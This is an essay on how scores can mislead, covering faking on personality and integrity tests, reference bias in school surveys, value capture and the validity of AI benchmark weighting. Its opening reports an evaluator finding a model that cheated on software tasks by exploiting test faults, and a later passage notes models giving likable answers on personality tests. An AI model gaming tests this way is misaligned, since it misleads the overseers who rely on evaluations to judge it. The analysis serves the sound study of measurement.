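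How evaluators count runs in which a model cheats can matter more than anything else about its score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of different lengths to estimate its time horizon. Here, that means the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

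| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which probably underrates a model that could have done some of the tasks honestly. Discarding those attempts, which sounds more neutral, removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

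## How people respond when their character is scored

It is harder to check whether a job applicant is exaggerating than whether an AI agent copied an answer. An evaluator can read the record of what the agent did, but if an applicant strongly agrees that she is a productive person, the employer can't look up whether she is.

Most personality inventories that employers use cover some or all of the "Big Five" traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion, openness to experience and emotional stability. The scoring resembles that of the HEXACO-60, except that the scorer also compares each trait score with those of a reference group. One common scale sets the group's average at 50 and its standard deviation at 10, so a score of 60 is higher than about 84% of the group's scores. The employer can then hire the highest scorers or reject everyone below a cut-off.

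Integrity tests are scored the same way. Some ask directly about theft and other misconduct, including the applicant's own, so an applicant who has stolen fails them only by admitting it. Others ask about traits, such as dependability, that tend to go with good conduct.

### How much applicants exaggerate

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher by 0.45 standard deviations on conscientiousness, 0.44 on emotional stability, 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. The average applicant therefore scored above about two thirds of non-applicants on conscientiousness. For some jobs, such as sales, the ranking of traits by size of gap changed substantially, so applicants apparently exaggerate whatever traits they think the job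 needs.

These gaps are smaller than in experiments where people are told to fake, which suggests that real applicants fake less than they could. But these estimates may be low. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) puts Birkeland and colleagues' average at 0.30 and cites two later estimates of 0.53 and 0.70.

Applicants may also really differ from other people, so it is better to test the same people twice. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* pooled 20 studies that did this and found moderately higher scores when a job was at stake. For *Do applicants fake?*, researchers asked people who had applied for a job to take the test again, this time honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a change the researchers required before ruling out chance.

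Some of this exaggeration is not lying. In *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007), Robert Dipboye, a former journal editor in the field, suspects that outright lies are a small part of the problem. His students often could not tell what a statement such as "I seldom toot my own horn" meant. Someone who agrees that she is a leader may sincerely be describing what she could become.

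### Whether exaggeration spoils the prediction

If every applicant added the same amount to her score, the ranking would stay the same and the employer would lose nothing. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, called the worry about inflated scores a red herring. They pooled research on social desirability scales, which are sets of statements meant to catch people who describe themselves too favourably. Scores on these scales did not predict job performance, and removing their influence from personality scores did not make those scores worse at predicting it. The scales also partly reflected real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness.

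Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, replied that exaggeration can change who gets hired while barely affecting the correlation between test scores and job performance. Suppose, for example, that scores follow a bell curve, and that 50 of 1,000 applicants add two standard deviations to theirs while the rest answer accurately. The correlation between the scores and the true trait falls only from 1 to 0.92. A test that would have correlated 0.20 with job performance still correlates 0.18, and hardly any study is large enough to detect the difference. Yet about 26 of the 50 highest scorers will be exaggerators. Those 26 average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the true trait, while the honest applicants in the top 50 average 2.3.

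Rosse and colleagues studied people applying for mostly seasonal jobs with a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort. The applicants took a personality inventory that included a scale for detecting distorted answers. So did 73 current employees, who knew that managers would not see their answers. Rosse and colleagues called an applicant's distortion extreme if it was at least three standard deviations above the employees' average. Of the 162 applicants with complete results, 21 met that standard, including seven of the eight who scored highest on conscientiousness.

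When Rosse and colleagues corrected the conscientiousness scores by subtracting the distortion scores, four of the new top eight still had extreme distortion scores.

Eight people is a tiny group, and some of the seven may have been unusually well behaved. The employees had little reason to fake, but their distortion scores still had an average correlation of 0.23 with the components of conscientiousness, compared with 0.43 among applicants. So the distortion scale probably measures some real conscientiousness, as Ones and her co-authors said, as well as a good deal of faking, and an employer who subtracts it penalises applicants for both.

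More direct evidence now favours the critics. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well personality tests predict job performance when little depends on the result and when a job does. In studies matched across the two settings, the correlation between scores and performance was 0.27 at low stakes and 0.12 at high stakes. In a larger set of unmatched studies, the figures were 0.17 and 0.13. Applicants in the top 5% score about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean on average. An employer who hires them can expect performance 0.56 standard deviations above average if the correlation is 0.27, but only 0.25 if it is 0.12. A firm that validates a test on current employees, who have little at stake, and then uses it on applicants may therefore get less than half the benefit it expects.

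*Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, a review by Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), also concludes that faking lowers the tests' validity but leaves them some useful predictive power. The tests had little predictive power to begin with, and Kevin Murphy, another of the former editors, thinks faking distracts from this worse problem. He recalls a leading researcher's estimate that the Big Five together would account for about 15% of the variation in job performance, even with the most optimistic corrections, and he considers that too high.

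### The dispute over integrity tests

The evidence on integrity tests is more contested. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, which made the tests respectable in 1993, reported a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. In 2012, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation with job performance of 0.15. It was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in studies by other people.

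A publisher that ran ten studies and released the best five would produce a gap like this, much as an AI company does when it tests many versions and reports one. But publishers might also have better access to suitable workplaces, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that the new analysis covered only part of the available data. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, answered that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could obtain met their criteria. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to resolve the disagreement by examining only studies that tested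 applicants and later measured their conduct without asking them about it. Sackett and Schmitt could not explain why the two sides' results differed, because neither side had documented all the estimates it used.

Neal Schmitt, one of the former editors, had already pointed out a circularity in the research on integrity tests. Many of the tests ask people whether they have stolen, and many of the studies check the results by asking them the same thing. He compared this to giving the same test twice. He looked for studies of applicants in which someone other than the applicant had measured theft and found seven, with an average correlation of 0.09. An employer who buys an integrity test to prevent theft should probably expect a correlation close to that.

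### Questions that force a choice

A test can make exaggeration harder by asking people to choose between flattering statements. Instead of rating "I finish what I start", an applicant must say whether it describes her better than "I cheer people up". If both sound equally good, she has little reason to choose the less accurate one.

This format creates a scoring problem. Suppose each question asks an applicant to rank three statements, about diligence, kindness and sociability, and her first choice earns 2 points, her second 1 and her third 0. After ten questions, everybody has 30 points. Anna is extremely diligent, very kind and fairly sociable. Ben is a little lazy, rather unkind and thoroughly unsociable. Both rank diligence first, kindness second and sociability third every time, so both score 20, 10 and 0. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which of a person's traits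 is strongest, but not whether Anna is more diligent than Ben, which is what the employer wants to know.

An ipsative test, in which one trait's score can rise only if another's falls, is not necessarily hard to fake. Someone applying to be an accountant can guess that diligence matters more than sociability and choose it every time. In Martínez and Salgado's analysis, faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.27 standard deviations on ipsative tests but by only 0.49 on "quasi-ipsative" tests, which loosen that link between traits.

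The fairest comparison of forced-choice and ordinary personality tests uses both to measure the same traits. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, and found that faking raised scores by 0.41 on forced-choice tests and 0.75 on ordinary ones. For the traits that a particular job called for, faking raised scores by 0.61 and 0.99, respectively. The two formats predicted about equally well overall, but forced-choice tests predicted better when people were faking.

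Cao and Drasgow's *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019) puts the inflation on forced-choice tests much lower, at 0.06. Martínez and Salgado give a good reason to distrust this figure. Most of the data came from one study of more than 120,000 people, in which the supposedly honest group took the test alongside a real selection process. Nobody told them that this test was only for research. If both groups were trying to impress, the small difference between them is weak evidence that the format reduces faking.

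A measure that is harder to fake can still be worse. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, compared an AI chatbot's personality assessments of 159 candidates and other professionals with their results on ordinary tests. The chatbot's assessments showed less social desirability bias but predicted less well.

### Applicants who ask a chatbot

Applicants can now also ask an AI model which answers to give. Phillips and Robie (2023), in *Can a computer outfake a human?*, told several models to fake two personality tests. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, outdid 99.6% of students on a test that people find easy to fake and 91.8% on one that is supposed to resist faking. But *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 working adults with 100 runs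 of ChatGPT and found that ChatGPT did not consistently do better unless it received coaching.

It is harder to establish how many applicants use generative AI in hiring assessments. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, asked 5,675 applicants in 2024 whether they had used it. Fewer than 3% said they had used generative AI alone, though up to 19% said they had combined it with tools such as search engines. The reported rate had risen by 2025. Warning applicants about the consequences lowered the reported rate, but a warning could make people less willing to admit using AI as well as less willing to use it.

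Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, avoided this problem by looking at scores instead of confessions. They compared the scores of large numbers of applicants on two cognitive tests and one personality test before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the averages barely changed. On the personality test, this may be because AI adds little, since applicants can work out for themselves whether an employer wants people who dislike wasting time. The cognitive tests are better evidence that cheating was rare, because a chatbot can supply answers the applicant doesn't know. Still, a few heavy users would hardly change the averages, and they could crowd into the top of the list as the exaggerators did in the example of 1,000 applicants.

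### Scoring self-control in schools

Schools became interested in character scores in the 2010s, after research linked qualities such as self-control and grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) to success in school. The psychologist Angela Duckworth did much of the work on grit, but in 2015 she and David Yeager argued that the existing questionnaires were unfit for judging schools, partly because pupils might fake their answers and partly because honest pupils compare themselves with the people around them, which psychologists call reference bias.

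Suppose that Maya and Leo each hand in eight of every ten pieces of homework on time. Maya's classmates hand in nearly all of theirs, so she rates herself 2 out of 5 for being hard-working. Leo's classmates hand in half, so he rates himself 4. If the other pupils answer in the same way, Leo's school will get the higher score for self-control even though the pupils at Maya's school have more of it. Reference bias is worse than most of the errors in a job applicant's test, because a head teacher who persuades pupils that handing in all their homework on time is normal could improve their behaviour and lower the school's score at the same time.

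*Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* (Lira, O'Brien, Duckworth, Yeager and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies of 229,685 adolescents. Those whose schoolmates did better academically rated their own self-regulation lower and held higher standards for it. If they really had less self-regulation, they should also have done worse on tasks designed to measure it, but they did not.

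Behavioral tasks are not an easy replacement for questionnaires. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reached the conclusion in its title. Duckworth and Yeager never wanted to abandon questionnaires either. *Do Students with Varying Academic Ability Benefit Equally from Personal Qualities?* cites them for the view that self-reports are arguably the best measure of internal states, since people can draw on many observations of themselves.

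Another proposal is forced choice, which *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* describes as immune to reference bias by design. That claim seems too strong. If Maya's school has raised her standards for diligence but not for kindness, she may well choose "I am kind" over "I work hard" as the better description of herself, and her diligence score will fall just as it did before.

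California nearly tested what happens when schools have a stake in such scores. In 2013, the CORE districts, a group of urban school districts, received permission to replace the federal system for judging schools with their own, Local News Matters reports. Academic results made up 60% of their index, according to the Data Quality Campaign (2018). The other 40% came from measures such as absenteeism, suspensions and pupils' social and emotional skills. (A school can lower its suspension rate immediately by no longer suspending pupils.) *Development and Implementation of Student Social-Emotional Surveys in the Core Districts* describes how the districts chose four skills for pupils to report on: self-management, social awareness, self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to succeed) and growth mindset (the belief that ability can grow with effort).

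State officials were wary. *Urban schools test for grit but will it improve scores* (CalMatters, 2016) quotes one of them, Kirst, who called the related field of school climate surveys "pretty embryonic". Martin West, a Harvard professor who had studied CORE's surveys, supported including them in the index and wanted to learn from the results.

The full index was due to take effect in 2016 but was never tried, because a federal law passed in 2015 made the special permission unnecessary. The Rennie Center (2017), an education policy organisation, noted that nobody had yet tested these measures under high stakes and that schools or pupils might game them. According to PACE, a California research centre, the districts kept collecting the data anyway. CHC reports that the districts' director later said neither the districts nor the state planned to judge schools by the results, though he added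 that some schools were consistently good at developing these skills.

*Trends in Student Social-Emotional Learning* (West, Fricke and Pier, 2018) used survey answers from nearly 400,000 pupils in grades 4 to 12, for whom little depended on the results. Pupils' ratings of their own self-management, social awareness and self-efficacy all declined after grade 6. Pupils may become less self-controlled as they get older, or they may start to expect more of themselves, and we can't tell which from a questionnaire alone.

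### Points for good conduct in Rongcheng

China has no single national score for its citizens, despite many reports that it does, but some cities have run their own schemes. The best known is in Rongcheng, in Shandong province, where residents started with 1,000 points. The journalist Simina Mistreanu described the scheme in *Foreign Policy* in 2018. A traffic ticket lost them 5 points, and a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act, added 30. Residents could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity. High scorers got cheaper winter heating and better terms on bank loans, and they could rent public bicycles without a deposit.

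Unlike a questionnaire, this scheme scores what people do, so nobody can gain points just by claiming to be generous. But it scores only what officials record. A resident who volunteers in the city's programme earns points, while one who spends the same evenings looking after a sick neighbour may not. Anyone who wants cheap heating therefore has a reason to choose the city's programme over helping the neighbour. The same problem arises when a teacher's bonus depends on basic skills.

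One resident told Mistreanu that drivers now always stopped at pedestrian crossings. He said they had worried about losing points at first, but then got used to it. This is plausible, and pedestrians are equally safe whatever makes drivers stop. But it is weak evidence, because it comes from one man talking to a foreign reporter, there is no similar city for comparison, and ordinary traffic fines might have achieved as much.

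### When people adopt the score as their goal

The drivers in that account first stopped for the points and later stopped out of habit. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about the opposite change, in which people who care about something come to care about its score instead. He calls this value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and she comes to base her decisions on that version. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps, or go to university to understand the world and end up caring about grades.

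Value capture differs from ordinary gaming. An applicant who exaggerates her tidiness to get a job still knows how tidy she is and what she wants. After value capture, she would want the high score itself and have no reason to notice what it leaves out. Nguyen also objects that a public metric has to suit everyone who uses it, so a person who adopts it gives up the chance to fit her values to her own life.

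Step counters are a good test of this argument because they help many people. Dena Bravata and colleagues pooled studies of them in 2007 and found that, in randomised trials, people with a counter walked about 2,500 more steps a day than people without one. Users' blood pressure also fell, and having a daily target seemed to matter. A person who once sat all day and now walks because she cares about her step count has gained a good deal, even if her new goal is cruder than "health". But she starts to lose out when she skips a swim because it won't add to her step count.

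This fits with something that Nguyen himself says about games. A player can care intensely about points for an evening and then put them aside, and there is nothing wrong with that. So a score seems to do most good where it follows its purpose closely and people can easily drop it. Stopping at crossings meets the first condition well. Honesty meets it badly, because part of being honest is telling the truth when nobody is counting. (Whether anyone could put a person's overall goodness into a number is a further question.)

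Nguyen's examples show that value capture can happen but not how often. The research on job applicants suggests that it isn't automatic. Many who raised their scores when applying gave less flattering answers once the job no longer depended on the test, so they had evidently kept their view of themselves separate from the score. But they took the test only once with a job at stake. A pupil who gets a self-control grade every term, or a resident who can lose points every day, has far more opportunity to adopt the score as their own standard.

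### Language models that take personality tests

Researchers also give personality tests to language models, which tend to choose desirable answers. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports a 2024 study in which models appeared more extraverted and less neurotic when they received many questions at once. GPT-4's answers shifted by about 1.2 human standard deviations, nearly three times the gap in conscientiousness that Birkeland and colleagues found between applicants and other people.

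The shift toward likable answers grew with the number of questions, which suggests that the model responds to a single question about worrying as ordinary conversation but to twenty in a row as a personality test. The researchers argue that training on human feedback rewards likable answers in general, and that the habit carries over to personality tests.

Calling this faking may be misleading. An applicant who fakes has a true answer in mind and gives a different one, whereas a model may have no settled level of neuroticism to misreport. If its answers change with the number of questions on the page, neither the flattering answers nor the plainer ones are clearly the real ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of the shift may not apply to current models, but newer models also learn from rewards.

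*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) extends the concern from questionnaires to everything a model writes about itself. The paper warns that models can imitate humility, empathy and caution without any stable disposition behind them. A model may refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply after a small change, or write "I may be wrong" as often when it is right as when it is wrong. The paper proposes testing behaviour under varied conditions instead.

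Humility is fairly easy to test. An evaluator can ask a model a thousand factual questions, have it state its confidence in each answer, and check whether about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The model can't improve its result by describing itself as modest. Training on similar questions might improve the result, but the model could then be well calibrated on trivia and still overconfident about medical advice.

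## Why general ability and overall character resist a single number

Combining a person's traits into one score for character, or a model's results into one score for ability, would be hard even if applicants answered honestly, no benchmark had leaked, and nobody gained from a high score. People disagree about what to include and how much each part should count.

Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, ask what it would take to build a "moralometer", an instrument that shows how morally good someone is overall compared with other people. They set four requirements: there must be general facts about how good people are, and the instrument must correctly identify good and bad traits, weight them correctly, and apply clearly and consistently to different people, groups and times.

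### What a moral score would need

A moralometer can use flexible or fixed criteria. With flexible criteria, the rater decides what counts. In the simplest version, the rater answers the question "How moral is Geoff?" with a number from 0 to 100. With fixed criteria, researchers decide in advance what to measure and how to weight it. They might average a person's scores for compassion, honesty, fairness and loyalty, or combine records of charitable donations and meat-eating.

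If there were no general moral facts, neither fixed criteria nor flexible ratings could measure overall character. Sun and Schwitzgebel set aside the extreme view that not even genocide is wrong for everyone, but they take milder doubts seriously. Communities may reasonably differ over how much people should share with neighbours and relatives. Giving away a $100 windfall may be less admirable if the giver's children need dental work. Fixed criteria will miss such details, while a flexible rating can allow for them if the rater knows the circumstances.

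Researchers who want to score moral character can define it by consensus or by an ethical theory, and both approaches have problems. People largely agree about which traits are morally relevant. When students at two American universities rated the moral relevance of a list of traits, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.98. But people can still disagree about who is moral. Campaigners for and against abortion rights, for example, may each consider themselves highly moral and the other side immoral. A consensus can also be wrong, as it was when most people accepted slavery. Researchers who rely on an ethical theory have to pick one. A strict utilitarian might say that it is better to give $20,000 to the global poor than to spend it on your child's university fees, and many people would not recognise a score built on that principle as a measure of goodness.

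Even people who agree on a list of virtues may not be able to weigh them against each other. They may not know, for example, whether a stingy but fair person is better than a generous one who plays favourites. Sun and Schwitzgebel think that such questions often have no exact answer, although rough comparisons are possible. Stalin was morally worse than Martin Luther King, whatever virtues Stalin had and vices King had.

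The main weakness of flexible ratings is inconsistency. Two raters may have different things in mind when they call someone moral, and a reader can't tell from the number what each rater meant. Fixed criteria record the same facts about everybody, but the same fact can mean different things, since a $10 donation is a much larger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. Sun and Schwitzgebel consider purely flexible measures untenable and fixed ones better but still very difficult to defend.

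### Where the evidence about a person could come from

Researchers would also need evidence about each person's conduct. Even honest self-reports can rank people in the wrong order, though they are the easiest evidence to collect and people know more than anyone else about what they have done and why. Someone who understands sexism well may notice traces of it in herself, while someone who understands it poorly notices none and gives himself a perfect score. In one study that Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial trait except obeying the law.

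Friends and colleagues have less reason to protect the person's self-image, but each of them sees only part of that person's life. The ideal informant knows the person well and doesn't particularly like them, but such informants are rare. People tend to nominate informants who think well of them, and informants' ratings are on average even more favourable than self-ratings.

Direct observation avoids relying on opinions, but behaviour can be a poor guide to motives. Many vegetarians, for example, avoid meat mainly for their health. Researchers often call people selfish if they keep money in an experiment instead of donating it, yet 47% of online workers in one study gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus. The easiest behaviour to observe, such as lying about a coin flip in a laboratory, may also reveal little about how someone lives. Saving a stranger's life reveals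 more, but few people get the chance, and people hide common wrongs such as cheating on a spouse.

Biological measures such as brain scans and genetic tests are hard to fake, but Sun and Schwitzgebel judge all existing ones too indirect or noisy to support conclusions about an individual's morality.

### Whether general ability is a cause or a summary

What the total is supposed to represent also matters. Psychologists call compassion a reflective construct if a compassionate disposition causes the behaviour that researchers measure, such as comforting friends, helping strangers and giving to charity. These kinds of behaviour should then tend to occur together.

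A formative construct is a summary of its parts. Sun and Schwitzgebel's example is socioeconomic status, which researchers usually calculate from income, education, occupational prestige and wealth. A pay rise increases a person's status without changing her education. The parts need not be correlated. Overall goodness could be formative too, for example if it meant the total good someone does minus the total harm.

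If one cause drives all the results, any sensible weighting of good indicators will produce nearly the same ranking. The weights matter more for a formative construct because they are part of its definition, so two people who use different weights are measuring different things.

Some benchmark results suggest that general AI capability is reflective, meaning that a single underlying ability produces the scores on different tests. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which then averaged six benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for 76% of the variation in scores. The models ranked almost identically on two of the benchmarks, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), with a correlation of 0.96.

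However, the common cause may not be what we ordinarily call intelligence. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that it could be the size of the models and the amount of training text. Similarly, reading, arithmetic and throwing distance all improve together across a primary school because older children are better at all three, but among ten-year-olds, throwing distance barely predicts reading ability.

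Sha and Zhao found a similar reversal among AI models. Across the whole leaderboard, scores on mathematics problems (MATH) and on puzzles that require several steps of reasoning (MuSR) correlated at about 0.5. In a selection of 188 mostly better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. Size can't be the whole explanation, since adjusting for it left a correlation of 0.32 across the whole leaderboard and barely changed the negative correlation in the selection.

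Researchers can also use confirmatory factor analysis to compare theories about which hidden causes best explain a pattern of right and wrong answers, as *AI Cartography* (2026) does with about 4,240 models. A good fit can support a theory about the number of causes but can't establish what they are.

Changing one ability and seeing what happens to the rest is a more revealing check. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, the general-knowledge test, has 1,763 questions about law and only 303 about chemistry, so a plain average over all questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. A developer can raise a model's average by training it on legal questions without improving its chemistry, and Sühr and colleagues think calling this an increase in general intelligence would be absurd.

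General AI capability seems partly reflective, because models tend to improve at many tasks together as they get larger and receive more training. But leaderboard averages are formative, because anyone can raise the average by raising one of its component scores.

### How the weights can decide the winner

Sun and Schwitzgebel illustrate the weighting problem with two imaginary people, Abigail and Chien-Ho. Abigail is more compassionate and fair, while Chien-Ho shows more respect for authority and more purity, meaning that he avoids conduct some people find degrading. Suppose their scores out of 10 are as follows.

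| | Compassion | Fairness | Respect | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Chien-Ho | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

A judge who weights all four traits equally gives Abigail 6 and Chien-Ho 6.5. A judge who cares only about compassion and fairness gives Abigail 8 and Chien-Ho 6. If compassion and fairness together have a share w of the weight, Abigail's total is 8w + 4(1 − w) and Chien-Ho's is 6w + 7(1 − w), so Abigail scores higher when w exceeds 60%. The two judges can agree completely about how Abigail and Chien-Ho behave and still disagree about which of them is better.

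AI models can also change rank when a score weights their abilities differently. *StoreBench* (2026) tests AI agents on running a store, and its standard score is 70% business results, 20% reliability and 10% continuity. On that score, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538. When the weights changed to 50%, 40% and 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol won by 0.619 to 0.608, because it was more reliable while Gemini scored higher on business results. With continuity fixed at 10%, Gemini leads only when business results count for more than about 59%. Which model a shop owner should prefer therefore depends on whether they can tolerate occasional failures.

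Some rankings hardly depend on the weights. The top four models and the last one on StoreBench kept their places. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, tried several other weightings, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first under all of them. No model moved more than one place. Changing the weights matters most when two models are close overall but have different strengths.

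The choice of weights mattered a good deal on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for its six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 models came first at least once. When the weights were close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of cases. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

Choosing tests also means choosing weights. Including both BBH and MMLU-Pro, which rank models almost identically, counts nearly the same information twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

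A short calculation shows how well a total can represent two tests at once. Rescale both sets of scores to have a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The covariance of the sum with either test is 1 + ρ, and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2ρ. The correlation between the sum and either test is therefore

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ) / 2).

Changing the weights would raise the total's correlation with one test but lower its correlation with the other, so this is the highest correlation a total can have with both. For BBH and MMLU-Pro it is 0.99, so combining the scores loses almost nothing. For two tests with a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.87. For mathematics and multi-step puzzles among the 188 better-known models, it is only 0.42, so somebody choosing among those models would do much better looking at the two scores separately.

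### How often benchmarks leave the construct unclear

Nobody can choose sensible weights without first saying what the total should measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers do this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. After an AI model helped screen the results, 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark and answered a list of questions about each.

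Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, because the term had many possible meanings or no clear one, so only about 41% of the papers offered a widely accepted definition. In 61.2% of the papers, the benchmark was meant to measure a combination of several abilities, which Bean and colleagues recommend scoring separately. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

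These figures depend on judgment, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some of the most influential ones. A benchmark can still be useful when people dispute the definition of what it measures, since people also argue about the definition of poverty and still measure it.

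The arithmetic test GSM8k shows how a sound benchmark can be used to support too broad a claim. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its makers also presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but it takes a separate argument to show that skill at school mathematics reflects reasoning in general.

Researchers don't agree on what "reasoning" means for an AI model. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers had almost no consensus on how to define AI reasoning, or on whether models reason at all. The participants also discussed what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name.

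Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. If they do, they should rank the models in a similar order. Knowledge benchmarks ranked the models similarly, as did reasoning benchmarks, but the rankings agreed about as well between the two groups as within each, so the two labels hardly distinguished anything. Many safety benchmarks ranked the models differently from others with the same label. Correlations between bias benchmarks, for example, were often close to zero or negative.

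In one example from BBQ, a widely used bias test, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

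Shared use of an AI model as the grader predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared label did. Desai and colleagues warn that low agreement does not prove the tests are poor, because "bias" may cover several different problems. If so, an average of bias scores would be formative, and whoever computes it would have to justify the weights.

### What ten points are worth

Even with a clear definition of what is being measured and agreed weights, a ten-point gain may not represent the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. The main set of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, has 300 problems, so ten points are 30 problems. Suppose a model learns one technique that solves 30 similar problems, and its score rises from 30% to 40%. To reach 50%, it has to learn 30 unrelated techniques. The two gains look equal on a graph, although the second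 required far more learning.

How much a test score rises as a model improves depends on which problems the test's makers choose, so a score of 50% on FrontierMath doesn't mean that a model is halfway to automating mathematics. If a test has many problems of about the same difficulty, a small improvement in ability at that level will raise the score a lot, while a large improvement will barely raise it at levels with few problems. A sudden rise in the score may therefore mean that progress has sped up, or that the model has reached a level of difficulty where the test has many problems.

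A higher score on a mathematics test usually means that a model is better at that kind of problem, but not always. Suppose one model solves 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest ones, while another solves 40% and 20%. The proportion of hard problems in the test determines which model scores higher, and mathematicians could reasonably disagree about which is better at mathematics.

Unclear units also make averages unreliable. Suppose model A scores 50 on each of two tests, while model B scores 30 on the first and 75 on the second. B has the higher average, 52.5 to 50. If the second test's makers then replaced some of its medium-difficulty problems with harder ones, B might score 65 on it while A still scored 50. B's average would fall to 47.5, below A's, although neither model had changed and B still led on the second test.

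Personality scores have the same weakness. They show where someone stands in a group, but not whether the step from 50 to 60 represents as much extra honesty as the step from 60 to 70. Some measures, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, do have units that mean something outside the test.

### How much a single score can still do

Single scores can still be useful. Sun and Schwitzgebel treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on how a measure is used. Crude ratings are good enough for an entertaining list of historical figures, and will reliably put Gandhi above Mussolini. Hiring requires far more accuracy, because the candidates are much more alike and a mistake harms someone. Sun and Schwitzgebel expect that any practical moralometer would have at most a medium correlation with people's real goodness. Such an instrument could be accurate enough to compare the averages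 of two large groups, if the errors are similar in both, but it would misjudge many individuals.

Narrower traits are easier to measure. People agree more about what counts as compassion than about what counts as goodness. They agree even more about extraversion, for which self-ratings, friends' ratings and observed behaviour match fairly well. A researcher who wants to know whether a philosophy class leads students to eat less meat needs only a record of what they eat. An employer probably cares more about whether a nurse will be kind to patients than about her overall goodness.

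A broad concept can still be measurable. Questionnaires based on different theories of well-being tend to give similar results, even though philosophers disagree about what well-being is almost as much as they disagree about morality. This may be because friendship and meaningful activity are good for people on nearly every theory. If the main virtues turned out to correlate as strongly, a score for overall character would be much easier to defend.

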